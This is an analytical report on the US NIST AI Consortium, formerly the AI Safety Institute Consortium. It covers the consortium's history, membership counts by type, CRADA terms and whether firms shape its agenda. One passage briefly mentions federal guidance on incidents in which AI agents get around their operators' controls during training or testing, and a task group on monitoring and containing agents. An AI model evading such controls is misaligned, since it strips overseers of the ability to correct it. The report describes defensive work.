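# The US AI Safety Institute Consortium: who its members are and whether industry shapes its work

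## What is the NIST AI Consortium?

The NIST AI Consortium is a group of companies, universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies that help the US government work out how to measure artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, launched it in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) and gave it its present name in May 2026. Its members include developers of some of the most advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. NIST's member list, updated on 20 October 2026, also includes the bank JPMorgan Chase, the tractor maker Deere, the New York Public Library and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

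Only organisations can join. Each applies with a short letter of interest describing the expertise, products, data or models it would bring. Organisations that NIST accepts sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and outside parties.

### What NIST does

NIST is a measurement agency that develops test methods and reference measurements and helps private bodies write technical standards. It does not regulate AI, so it cannot license a model, fine the company that sells it or order it off the market. Its main publication on AI, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary, as NIST (2023) noted when it called for consortium members. In the same announcement, Jacob Taylor, a senior adviser at NIST, described the agency's job as helping industry understand how to manage the risks in its products.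 NIST's work on AI therefore has an effect only where companies, buyers, lawmakers or other agencies choose to use it.

Several terms describe that work, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and drafts the letter the patient takes home, and advertises that 97 per cent of the letters are accurate.

A hospital can do little with that figure until it knows who judged the letters, which patients they concerned, and whether a wrong dose counted the same as a misspelt street name. Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something validly and repeatably. A test of the assistant is valid if its score tracks what the hospital cares about, and repeatable if a different laboratory running it gets about the same score. NIST calls the checks collectively testing, evaluation, verification and validation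 (TEVV). They establish whether a system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use, which here is writing discharge letters.

Interoperability work produces common formats, terms and methods so that different organisations' systems and test results can be used together. Suppose the hospital is choosing between two assistants, and one seller reports errors per letter while the other reports errors per thousand words. If both sellers had run the same test and filled in the same template, the hospital could compare the assistants quickly.

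The hospital's lawyers may want the seller to provide a conformity assessment as well as a number. A conformity assessment shows, by test, audit or certificate, that a product or process meets a stated requirement. For example, an outside auditor might certify that the assistant flags every letter in which it has changed a dose, though the certificate would be only as useful as that requirement.

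That requirement often comes from a voluntary consensus standard. The participants in a private standards body agree on the standard, and nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract makes it mandatory. Once the hospital writes the standard into its purchasing contract, a seller that ignores it loses the sale, so companies have a stake in the wording long before any law mentions it. NIST can influence the wording by preparing a preliminary standard, called a zero draft, with outside input and handing it to a private standards body.

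A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model underlying a product could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The hospital's assistant probably runs on a general-purpose language model that can also answer questions about microbiology or computer networks. A hospital would not ordinarily ask for this evaluation, because the risk is to the general public rather than its patients in particular.

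These kinds of work overlap. For example, two laboratories that agree on a common format for reporting biological-weapons tests are doing both interoperability and dangerous-capability work, and both kinds depend on measurement science. It is often hard to tell from a project's title which kind of work it serves.

### The consortium and the AI Safety Institute

Under its original name, the consortium is easy to confuse with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government office inside NIST. The government announced AISI on 1 November 2023 at an international AI summit in Britain, one day before NIST called for consortium members. AISI had its own leadership. AIwire (2024) reported that its head, Elizabeth Kelly, said its mandate was to develop guidelines, evaluate models and pursue fundamental research.

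Undated NIST slides show how AISI's duties differed from the consortium's. AISI was to test at least two unreleased frontier models (the most capable of their time) within 180 days. It was also to coordinate with other agencies on classified testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The slides list the consortium separately, under public-private partnerships, alongside bodies such as the Engineering Biology Research Consortium.

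In the hospital example, AISI's own staff might test the model underlying the assistant, if it were advanced enough. Consortium members would help work out what makes a good test. They would not pass or fail the assistant, because NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* (July 2026) rules out any evaluation of commercial products under the consortium.

NIST introduced the consortium as a "core element" of the institute. In remarks at the launch, published by NIST (2024), the agency's director gave it the task of connecting the institute's research and testing with the wider community working on AI safety. This did not give members authority over the institute or let them use its testing powers.

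In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST did not rename the consortium until almost a year later. The announcement and FAQs described the consortium as a project of NIST as a whole and did not mention CAISI. The formal tie between the two may have weakened, but guidance from October 2026 shows that CAISI and the consortium's members still work together.

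The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in official communications, though the new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that the intelligence agency NSA (2026) used in October. The page on which NIST takes letters of interest for the consortium, updated on 20 October, still has "NIST AI Consortium" in its heading, but the text below invites work on measuring super intelligence.

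### From the call for members to the autumn of 2026

NIST published its call for members on 2 November 2023, as part of its response to President Biden's executive order on AI. It wanted members to contribute expertise in fields from metrology to economic analysis, as well as models, data, products, infrastructure and space for visiting researchers. NIST extended the deadline from 2 December 2023 to 15 January 2024. It received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its page on the original consortium, where it also promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

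Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch, with more than 200 members, on 8 February 2024. The Commerce Department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* describes them as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established. The members worked in five areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), and the safety and security of models.

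The consortium's members first met in person in December 2024, during its first year, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) puts the membership at more than 290 by then and dates the meeting to 7 December. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST’s AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), a participating firm's account, gives the date as 3 December and describes a members-only event that people could also join remotely. The earlier date is more likely, since 7 December 2024 was a Saturday. Members presented work on a voluntary template for reporting risks, on safeguards against misuse, and on how to evaluate whether models could assist chemical or biological attacks.

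NIST had closed the consortium to new members by the time of the plenary and expected to take applications again in 2025, but it did not issue a new call until 29 May 2026. FedScoop, in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, described the call as the first news of the consortium in some time, and added that NIST had not publicly shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong, because NIST did publish a one-page summary of the plenary, though this is much less informative than minutes or a work programme would be. For the seventeen months after the plenary, FedScoop's description seems fair.

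On 29 May 2026 NIST announced the new name and a new scope covering AI measurement, innovation and adoption. Six task groups would replace the earlier working groups. Some of the old work would continue, and one of the six groups revived the earlier group on chemical and biological security. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. Two months later, NIST said in the FAQs that it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The phrase implies work had stopped or slowed, but NIST did not say when or why.

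There is little evidence of activity since August. In mid-October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) get around their operators' controls during training or testing. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, CAISSI wrote the document with the two other agencies, and members of the consortium's "Task Group 8" commented on it. This group, which deals with what agents can do and how to monitor and contain them, was not among the six that NIST announced in May, so NIST has evidently added it since.

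It is less clear whether Task Group 8 has met. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported in November that NIST still only planned to convene it. But the article was summarising a NIST report on a workshop held in May. That report also lists as future work a set of voluntary principles that closely resembles the guidance already out in October, so NIST probably drafted the report before the guidance appeared. If so, the members' comments came later and are the better evidence. They show only that some members reviewed a government document, not that the group had set itself a programme or finished any work of its own.

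Outsiders may not learn much more. NIST says on its letter-of-interest page that it will give members the complete list of the consortium's activities, with their goals and outcomes, but it doesn't promise this to the public. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in a fixed paragraph that NIST supplies, and NIST wants to see any opinion article before publication. Given these rules, an absence of public complaints or boasts from members is weak evidence about what happens inside the consortium.

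### The claim about industry influence

NIST can be accused of capture because it does its measurement work alongside hundreds of outside organisations, many of them companies that sell AI. Capture means that a public body is steered toward the interests of those it deals with and away from its public purpose. The accusation is first that firms dominate the consortium's membership, and second that this dominance shifts the agenda toward the interoperability and conformity tools that firms want, leaving less room for work such as dangerous-capability evaluation.

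The question of who the members are can mostly be answered by counting. Classifying them takes some judgement, because a trade association such as BSA | The Software Alliance represents software companies but isn't one. A count also cannot show which members participate or whom NIST listens to.

The claim that firms changed the consortium's agenda is harder to establish. It requires showing that the work changed, that it changed in a direction firms wanted, and that firms caused the change. Closeness to industry does not prove this, because NIST planned to work closely with industry before the consortium had any members. In November 2023, it said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry" and other stakeholders. The word "interoperable" in the 2026 mission is also weak evidence, because the Commerce Department had already referred to "interoperable and effective tools for safety"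 at the launch.

The consortium's stated purpose has changed. In February 2024 it was to lay the foundations of a measurement science "in AI safety"; in May 2026 NIST wanted a measurement science that would "promote the development and use of AI". A new president had taken office between those dates, and his administration's AI Action Plan had recommended the new direction in July 2025. Firms may well have welcomed the change, but anyone who credits them with it has to explain why the government would not have done the same with a quite different set of members.

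## Who are the members?

NIST has published two lists of the consortium's members, an inaugural one from February 2024 and a current one last updated on 20 October 2026. Firms make up just over half of each. The current list is shorter, and about 40 per cent of the original members no longer appear on it. The lists give only names, so they do not show when or why a member left.

### How the members divide

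NIST does not sort the consortium's members by type, so the classification and counts below are this report's own. A firm is an organisation that exists to sell goods or services. An industry body is a trade association or similar organisation whose members are mainly firms. Research centres and foundations attached to a university count as universities, including Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, even though it works much like a think tank. Government covers federal agencies and state departments. Everything else is an "other non-profit", including advocacy groups, hospital systems, a public library and research organisations funded largely by government contracts.

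NIST's inaugural list has 225 entries but only 222 members, because Humane Intelligence, the University of Oklahoma and the University at Buffalo each appear twice. Its current list has 190 entries but only 187 members, because Duquesne University, the University at Albany and the University at Buffalo each appear twice.

| Type of member | February 2024 | Share | October 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
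| Firms | 117 | 53% | 97 | 52% |
| Industry bodies | 13 | 6% | 13 | 7% |
| Universities | 36 | 16% | 41 | 22% |
| Other non-profits | 53 | 24% | 34 | 18% |
| Government | 3 | 1% | 2 | 1% |
| Total | 222 | 100% | 187 | 100% |

A modest majority of members come from business. Firms and industry bodies together made up 59 per cent of the list in both 2024 and 2026. Over that period, universities' share of the membership rose and non-profits' share fell.

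Some members are hard to classify. Elicit grew out of a non-profit laboratory but sells an AI research assistant, so it counts as a firm. BSI Group America also counts as a firm because it sells audits and certificates, although its British parent has no shareholders and serves as Britain's national standards body. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began under a charity's sponsorship and counts as a non-profit, although it does paid work for AI developers. MLCommons, which runs widely used AI benchmarks, is legally a non-profit, but companies make up much of its membership, so it counts as an industry body.

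The table counts the current entry "Kaiser Foundation Health Plan (KPMG LLP)" once, as a non-profit. The health plan is a non-profit, though it works with for-profit medical groups. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, had its own entry in 2024, so NIST has probably run two neighbouring names together.

None of these decisions changes the share of firms much. It would be between 51 and 54 per cent on both lists whether all five hard cases were counted as firms or none were. Splitting Kaiser from KPMG would add one firm in 2026, and merging Beckman Coulter with its owner Danaher, which is listed separately, would remove one.

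### What kinds of firm belong

The 97 firms on the current list have little in common. Some build the models that would be tested, some would buy those models, and others would be paid to run the tests.

| Kind of firm, October 2026 | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | 7 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Other technology companies | 44 | Apple, Cloudflare, IBM, Palantir |
| Consultancies and law firms | 13 | Deloitte, PwC, Gibson Dunn |
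| Sellers of AI testing or compliance services | 12 | Credo AI, Gray Swan, Intertek |
| Defence and aerospace contractors | 9 | Boeing, Lockheed Martin, RTX |
| Banks and other financial companies | 5 | Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Vanguard |
| Firms in other industries | 7 | Deere, Merck, Pacific Gas and Electric |

These boundaries are less exact than those in the first table. Palantir, for example, could go in either of two rows because it is a software company with large military contracts.

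The frontier developers are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which NIST lists under its newer name, SpaceXAI. The first six were already members in February 2024, and xAI is the only frontier developer added since. The seven make up less than 4 per cent of the membership. Any concern that they will shape how the government measures their models would therefore have to be based on what they can offer that other members can't, chiefly access to those models and to the staff who built them.

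Companies that sell testing and compliance services have the most direct commercial stake in conformity assessment, because a widely adopted standard for AI systems would create demand for checking whether systems meet it. They include established certification businesses such as BSI and Intertek, and young companies that sell software for documenting and assessing AI systems. One of the young companies, LatticeFlow AI (2024), announced in April 2024 that it had joined the consortium. The company described itself in the press release as the leading platform for building safe and trustworthy AI.

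Twelve probably undercounts the members with this kind of interest. Large accounting firms such as Deloitte, EY and PwC also sell advice and assurance on AI, but the table lists them as consultancies. Counting every consultancy and law firm as well would bring the total to 25 members, or about one in seven. The number of specialist sellers has not risen much since the inaugural list, which had about ten. Those included BABL AI and O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, neither of which is on the current list.

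Several of the companies that sell AI testing also do work largely unrelated to certification. Gray Swan attacks models to find their weaknesses, and Irregular, which NIST lists under its former name Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. Both joined after the inaugural list, and their skills are useful for evaluating dangerous capabilities. The number of commercial testers is therefore not enough to tell whether the consortium focuses more on conformity tools or on tests for severe harm.

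The most visible change in the business membership has been in defence. In February 2024 Northrop Grumman was the only large weapons manufacturer on the list, but Boeing, Lockheed Martin and RTX have since joined. The number of banks and other financial companies fell from ten to five, and Bank of America, Visa and Wells Fargo are among those no longer listed. Finance is still represented by several industry bodies, including the Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Finance.

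### Who has gone and who has joined

Of the 222 organisations on the inaugural list, 89 are missing from the current one, which has 55 new names. The missing organisations are 52 firms, 26 other non-profits, 8 universities, 2 government bodies and 1 industry body. The new names are 33 firms, 13 universities, 7 other non-profits, 1 industry body and 1 government body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

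Of the original non-profits, 49 per cent have left the list, only slightly more than the 44 per cent of original firms. The two groups differed more in how many new members arrived, with new firms replacing almost two-thirds of the firms that left and new non-profits replacing only about a quarter of the non-profits that left. Industry bodies were the most stable group, with 12 of the original 13 still listed.

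The best-known absences are organisations concerned with civil rights, privacy and work. They include:

- the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the technology arm of the main US trade-union federation, whose absence leaves no trade-union organisation on the list
- the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC)
- Data & Society, which researches the social effects of technology
- the Leadership Conference Education Fund's centre for civil rights and technology
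- UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organisation.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI are still members, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum have joined. But the current list has fewer members that work mainly on discrimination, surveillance or working conditions, and those that remain will each have more work to do if they want to take part in every task group.

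Non-profits that work mainly on severe risks from advanced AI fared much better. Seven were on the inaugural list and are still listed: Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI, FAR AI, METR, Redwood Research and SaferAI. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, the Future Society and the Future of Life Institute have since joined. In 2024, TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* called the Future of Life Institute's absence "an interesting omission". At least one group of this kind, SecureBio, which studies whether AI could help people make biological weapons, is no longer listed.

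People interested in dangerous capabilities make up a larger share of the consortium's members than they did at the launch, which suggests that the business-heavy membership has not crowded them out. Their expertise is still available to NIST, though this does not show whether the consortium gives them useful work.

There are also fewer organisations associated with openly released models and data than before. Hugging Face, which hosts models for others to download, is missing, as are Stability AI, EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI and the Common Crawl Foundation. Meta and the Linux Foundation's AI and data group remain. Nothing in the lists explains this, and five or six absences among 89 could be chance. The absences could still affect the work, because people who publish models openly may disagree with companies that keep theirs private about how a test should treat a model that anyone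 can modify.

Stanford, Princeton and New York University are no longer members. Stanford's single entry had covered three research groups, including its Center for Research on Foundation Models. The new university members include the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania and Virginia Tech, as well as two in Europe, Queen Mary University of London and the University of Genoa.

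"New" here means only that a name was not on the inaugural list. Several of these organisations joined long before NIST renamed the consortium:

- The World Privacy Forum (2024) announced its participation on 13 May 2024.
- GE Aerospace had joined by September of that year, according to AIN's *GE Aerospace Joins AI Safety Consortium* (2024).
- General Dynamics Information Technology announced that it had joined on 8 November, as Intelligence Community News' *GDIT joins NIST’s AI Safety Consortium* reported.

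The University of Illinois does not appear on the inaugural list, although Grainger College of Engineering's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* dates the university's provisional membership to 8 February 2024, the day of the launch. The list was therefore probably incomplete even on that day.

Some of the defence contractors and AI testers joined while the consortium still had "safety" in its name and President Biden was in office, so the new scope of May 2026 cannot explain all of these arrivals. For most of the 55, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin and xAI, the two lists do not show whether they joined before or after the renaming.

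### Why the list is shorter

The comparison with February 2024 understates how far membership has fallen, because the consortium kept growing after its launch. NIST continued to admit organisations that had applied before the January 2024 deadline. AIN put the membership at 280 in September 2024, and NIST put it at more than 290 that December. The current list has 187 members, over 100 fewer than in December 2024.

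In its May 2026 announcement, NIST wrote of "bringing together more than 280 organizations", but the sentence described the consortium's founding and does not show how many members it had in 2026. FedScoop interpreted the figure as the size to which the consortium had grown.

The totals also show that the two lists omit some members. If the consortium had more than 290 members in December 2024, at least 60 or so must have joined after the inaugural list. Only 55 names on the current list are new, and some of those may have joined after 2024. So at least ten organisations, and possibly many more, joined after the launch and left without appearing on either list. A membership list from late 2024 or 2025 would include their names, but no dated copy has been found. NIST does not appear to have explained the fall in membership.

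The most likely explanation for much of the drop is paperwork, since existing members had to sign the contract amendment to stay. In its answers to members' questions in July 2026, NIST said it had sent drafts to all original members "with active CRADAs", which implies that some members' agreements were no longer active. It told members that had received nothing to search their inboxes. Others had to ask for corrected drafts because the document misspelt their name or named the wrong lead researcher. After such a long quiet spell, some organisations will have lost the employee who dealt with the consortium, and they may be missing from the list only because nobody signed the amendment. NIST was still collecting signatures in late July, so some of the missing members could still return.

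Other members' names have disappeared because the organizations were bought or closed, not because they decided to leave the consortium. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, and Deloitte bought the business of Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Both buyers are still members. Benefits Data Trust, a charity that helped people claim public benefits, closed in 2024.

NIST marked five organisations on the inaugural list as provisional members: the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, the Coalition for Health AI, Lucid Privacy Group, Stability AI and Thomson Reuters. Three of them, including the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, are no longer listed and may never have joined fully. The union federation may have withdrawn, or it may never have completed its agreement.

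Some members had reason to be unhappy. In March 2024 a group of organisations, including consortium members, wrote to Commerce Secretary Raimondo asking NIST to keep "a broad view of 'AI safety'" that covered harms such as discrimination, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024). Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked* reports that a year later NIST circulated a revised agreement that removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from members' objectives. An organisation that had joined to work on fairness could reasonably have lost interest then.

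Data & Society offers the most detailed public evidence of discontent. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, its policy manager, Oduro (2025), recalled asking NIST in November 2023 to take up civil society's concerns in every working group. She wrote that NIST did not do so, and that a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. By June 2025 she found it "hard to imagine" that future collaborations would succeed, given industry's dominance and the administration's disregard for academia and civil society. But she did not announce that Data & Society was leaving, and she still described the consortium as having more than 280 organisations.

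Some signatories of the 2024 letter left the consortium, but not all did. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) lists Data & Society, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology among the signatories. All three were on the inaugural list, and the Center for Democracy and Technology is still a member. Accenture, BP, Pfizer and Visa, which are also gone from the list, are unlikely to have left in protest. Some advocacy groups may well have left because they disliked the consortium's direction, but their absence from the list does not prove it, and it would still leave most of the 89 departures unexplained.

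### What the headcount leaves out

A count of members gives OpenAI the same weight as Beck's Superior Hybrids, a seed company also on the current list. Both may have something useful to contribute, but only OpenAI can give researchers access to its unreleased models. That access may matter more than fifty other firms' views when researchers test whether advanced models could help with a cyberattack.

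A single entry can also cover a large and varied institution. Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) and engineering school share one entry, and APL announced that an institute they run jointly would lead the university's participation. At the University of Maryland, one of the two lead organisations is ARLIS, a research laboratory that supports the defence and intelligence agencies. The table counts both entries as universities, although much of the work behind them may be closer to a defence contractor's than to that of a philosophy department studying AI.

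The category of other non-profits also includes different kinds of organizations. MITRE, RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses do large-scale research for the government, while Queer in AI is a community of researchers and the New York Public Library is a library system. Treating all of them as a counterweight to industry would overstate how much civil society participates.

Some companies have more than one route into the consortium. Microsoft is a member, and so is GitHub, which it owns. Microsoft also belongs to three other consortium members, the Frontier Model Forum, BSA | The Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council. It therefore has several chances to have its concerns heard, although this does not give it five votes, and a trade association has to represent its other members as well.

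Membership is also a poor guide to how much work an organisation does. NIST warned at the outset that it could not guarantee it would use the products applicants proposed. One member may have several engineers writing test methods while another does little more than read emails. A small organisation that specialises in evaluation, such as METR, could easily do more of the technical work than a bank with hundreds of thousands of employees.

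NIST must already have some of the information needed for a better measure, because its rules require each member organisation's agreement to name everyone who contributes through it, even informally or temporarily. NIST could publish the number of people named by each member without much extra work. Those figures would include people who rarely turn up, so records of who attended task groups and who drafted each document would be more useful. These records would show whether firms do half the work, most of it or very little.

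## Who decides what the consortium does?

Formally, NIST decides what the consortium does. It controls admission, chooses the subjects and can change them when the government's priorities change. NIST does not mention member votes in its founding notice or FAQs. Members have less formal power because NIST cannot pay outside organisations under a CRADA, so the work depends on the staff, data and models that members choose to contribute.

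### How an organisation joins

NIST estimates that applicants need about five minutes to complete its letter-of-interest form. Each applicant describes its contribution and names the staff who would take part regularly and a principal investigator, who would be its main contact for research. An applicant that has not yet chosen a team can type "UNKNOWN".

NIST then screens the applicant, but it says only that it follows its "internal processes and procedures", so outsiders cannot tell what would rule an organisation out. Foreign organisations may apply and go through the same vetting. If the law bars a successful applicant from signing a CRADA, NIST may let it join under a different agreement.

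In its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST said it would choose among applicants with complete letters on a "first come, first served" basis. It repeated the rule in May 2026. The date of a letter therefore matters more than the kind of organisation that sent it. NIST does not reserve places for consumer groups or unions, or cap the number of firms.

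It is unclear how much the order of applications matters in practice. Order matters most when places are limited, and NIST has not announced a maximum. NIST now reviews new applications in batches, probably twice a year, so applying a few weeks before someone else in the same batch may make no difference. In 2023, NIST also planned to start work once it had enough letters to cover "all the necessary components and capabilities", which would have required it to look at what each applicant offered.

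NIST can also turn applicants down. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) said it would notify organisations that had sent letters when it had selected or declined them. Only about half of the letters had led to membership by December 2024, but this does not show how many applicants NIST rejected, because some may have lost interest or disliked the contract.

Federal law also requires NIST to apply some preferences. Under the section on CRADAs in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the director of a federal laboratory must give special consideration to small businesses and to consortia that include them. The director must also prefer businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture there any products based on inventions from the joint work. For an organisation under foreign control, the director considers whether the foreign government allows US organisations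 to make similar agreements.

Universities, foundations and other non-profits can sign CRADAs too, but the law contains no matching preference for them. That makes sense, because Congress created CRADAs largely to move research from federal laboratories into commercial use. So neither the selection rule nor the law behind it encourages NIST to balance business members with others.

Someone with the authority to bind the organisation legally must sign the CRADA. After that, a new colleague cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming them, and in July 2026 NIST was putting off such additions until it had finished its current round of amendments. The delay matters less to a large company, which can list a dozen people at the start, than to a small charity, which may have nobody eligible to attend for months if its only AI specialist resigns.

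NIST explains much less about how members get into particular task groups. The one exception is national-security research, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the May notice by a service that tracks federal rules. NIST may set up separate groups for it, with extra security requirements, and would have sole discretion over who took part. A member therefore cannot count on joining every group.

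### What members give and what they can keep

NIST asks members for expertise, models, data and facilities. These are contributions in kind, meaning goods or time instead of cash.

Under a CRADA, as the U.S. Code defines it, a non-federal partner may give money to a federal laboratory, but the laboratory may not give money to the partner. The laboratory may provide staff, services, equipment, facilities and intellectual property. Suppose a charity that represents patients wants to help write a test for the hospital's discharge-letter assistant. NIST could lend it a statistician and computing time, but could not use the CRADA to pay a nurse to spend three months checking letters for errors.

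This rule probably affects who does the work more than the admission rules do. A technology company can treat an engineer's time as a cost of doing business, especially if the resulting test might apply to its own products. The patients' charity has to pay the nurse's salary from donations or a grant. NIST can still pay for help through other contracts, and it lists the University of Maryland as a contractor in a separate consortium on food testing. But a non-profit can't assume joining the AI consortium will bring in money.

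The law allows members to pay NIST. A laboratory may accept funds from a CRADA partner and use them to hire people for the joint work, and those employees do not count toward the agency's staffing limits. A company could in principle pay for government staff to work on a subject that interests it, though there is no public evidence that any company has funded NIST staff through the AI consortium. The law also requires agencies to review their conflict-of-interest rules for situations that CRADAs are likely to create.

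PolicyRisk's claim that membership is free is doubtful. The law allows a laboratory to take money from its partners, and NIST refers to a "membership fee" in the sample CRADA for its food-testing consortium.

The food consortium's sample agreement shows how NIST can divide rights and decisions among many members. NIST announced that consortium on 27 May 2026, two days before it relaunched the AI one. Any clause in the sample may differ from the AI consortium's own template, which NIST gives to applicants that qualify.

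Intellectual property is one area where NIST has a choice. If a NIST employee helps make an invention under a CRADA, the law requires NIST to offer its partner the option of an exclusive licence within an agreed field. If there are several partners, they can collectively hold equivalent rights. A partner normally keeps inventions its staff make alone, in exchange for giving the government a free licence to use them. If NIST has given a partner exclusive rights to an invention, the government can require the partner to license it to others only in exceptional cases, such as an unmet health or safety need.

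In the food agreement, members turn down the licence option and everyone agrees to put inventions into the public domain. This suits measurement work because a test is of little use for comparing rival products if one rival owns it and can stop the others from running it. In the older FAQs for the AI consortium, NIST says only that the CRADA contains the intellectual-property terms.

The law also requires some secrecy. NIST must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from a partner during joint research. An AI developer that let NIST see how an unreleased model worked would have good reason to insist on this secrecy.

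The law also lets a laboratory director protect some results of the joint research for up to five years, including by exempting them from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), under which anyone can request federal records. This applies only to results that would have counted as a trade secret or confidential commercial information if a partner had supplied them. An agency can allow up to 30 years of protection if it decides that the information, such as nuclear technology, could reasonably need that long to reach the market.

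Suppose members test the hospital's assistant on a developer's own computers and find a flaw in the underlying model. If the details were commercially sensitive, NIST might be able to withhold them from a journalist for five years. This protection would not be automatic, because under the law a director "may" provide it. NIST wrote a five-year clause into the food agreement for information that its own staff generate using a member's contributions.

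None of this explains everything that NIST withholds. The names of the organisations in a task group and the dates of its meetings would rarely be trade secrets. The case for withholding letters of interest is even weaker, because NIST tells applicants to leave out proprietary information and warns that it will not treat anything they send as proprietary. It could therefore probably publish most of the letters with personal details removed, which would show what each member had offered to do.

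### Who controls the agenda

NIST has taken the consortium's purposes from the White House under both Biden and Trump. The 2023 founding notice listed nine areas of work, from benchmarks for harmful capabilities to tools for authenticating digital content, and described the project as serving the priorities of Biden's executive order. In the notice that relaunched the consortium, NIST (2026) cited a January 2025 Trump executive order and presented the new scope as "mandated by" the AI Action Plan.

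NIST has also kept the power to change the consortium's activities. On the current application page, it says they may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities" and with technical progress. NIST says it selected some of the focus areas according to domestic priorities, but does not say that members proposed or had to agree to them.

The expertise NIST asks for has changed along with the consortium's scope. The 2023 notice named 17 fields, while the October 2026 application page names 11. NIST removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods (which study technology together with the people who use it), and added security vulnerabilities. An organisation that studies discrimination could still apply under "governance" or "evaluation", but it would have to describe its work in the terms NIST now uses. NIST's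 control over admission therefore also gives it limited control over the agenda, because it affects who thinks it worth applying.

Some task groups were tied to government programmes from the start. One supports NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on making language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Members of these groups may greatly influence the methods, but the government set the purpose before they joined.

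Members have more scope to influence other parts of the consortium's work. NIST expects the consortium's activities to broaden as members build on earlier work. It calls zero drafts "stakeholder-driven", and it has asked one task group to identify and rank the gaps in the science of AI evaluation. If NIST acts on that ranking, the members who wrote it will have influenced the agenda even without a formal vote. PolicyRisk lists 13 possible focus areas from the May notice, including energy, agriculture and forensic science, while NIST planned to start with six task groups. NIST has not explained how members can take part in deciding which of the remaining subjects comes next.

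NIST's FAQs also do not cover who chairs the task groups or who approves their work. One possible arrangement is in the food agreement, which gives every member of that consortium at least one seat on a steering committee that discusses the research plan and follows its technical progress. The committee confers with a NIST manager, who has "final authority in all decisions".

The AI consortium also has a NIST manager. NIST does not mention a steering committee in its FAQs, though the consortium could have one. If it does, the committee's role may be advisory, judging by the food agreement.

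The 2026 amendment is the best evidence of how NIST and the consortium's members work together in practice. NIST wrote the new terms and required existing members to sign them. It described no process for negotiating the substance, much of which the Action Plan had already settled.

The consortium would be hard to run without a standard contract. If nearly 200 organisations could each negotiate their own terms, NIST would struggle to finish, and members would be working together under different rules. Under the food agreement, NIST can propose the same change to everyone and end the membership of any organisation that doesn't sign in time, so members can't veto a change, though they can leave if they dislike it.

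The term "member-driven" describes the consortium's daily work better than its direction, which members do not set. A task group can write a template for documenting AI models only if people from member organisations draft it, and those people will make many small decisions that NIST may never revisit.

Members can also influence the agenda by choosing not to work on a subject. NIST can put the subject on the list, but it has no obvious way to make an unpaid organisation work on it. Under the food agreement, members promise only "reasonable efforts". If 20 companies send engineers to write documentation templates and only two send anyone to design tests for biological misuse, the templates will probably be finished first, even if nobody voted for that and NIST's priorities haven't changed.

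This kind of influence is easy to miss because it doesn't appear in contracts or notices. It is also hard to prove, because slow progress on a difficult subject could come from firms' indifference, a shortage of specialists or a lack of good methods, and an outsider would struggle to tell which.

### What members may say in public

NIST's older FAQs still had the 2023 promise of "open and transparent" work when NIST last updated them in June 2025. NIST left the promise out of the current application page but kept the rest of the sentence, which describes the consortium as a hub for interested parties, almost unchanged.

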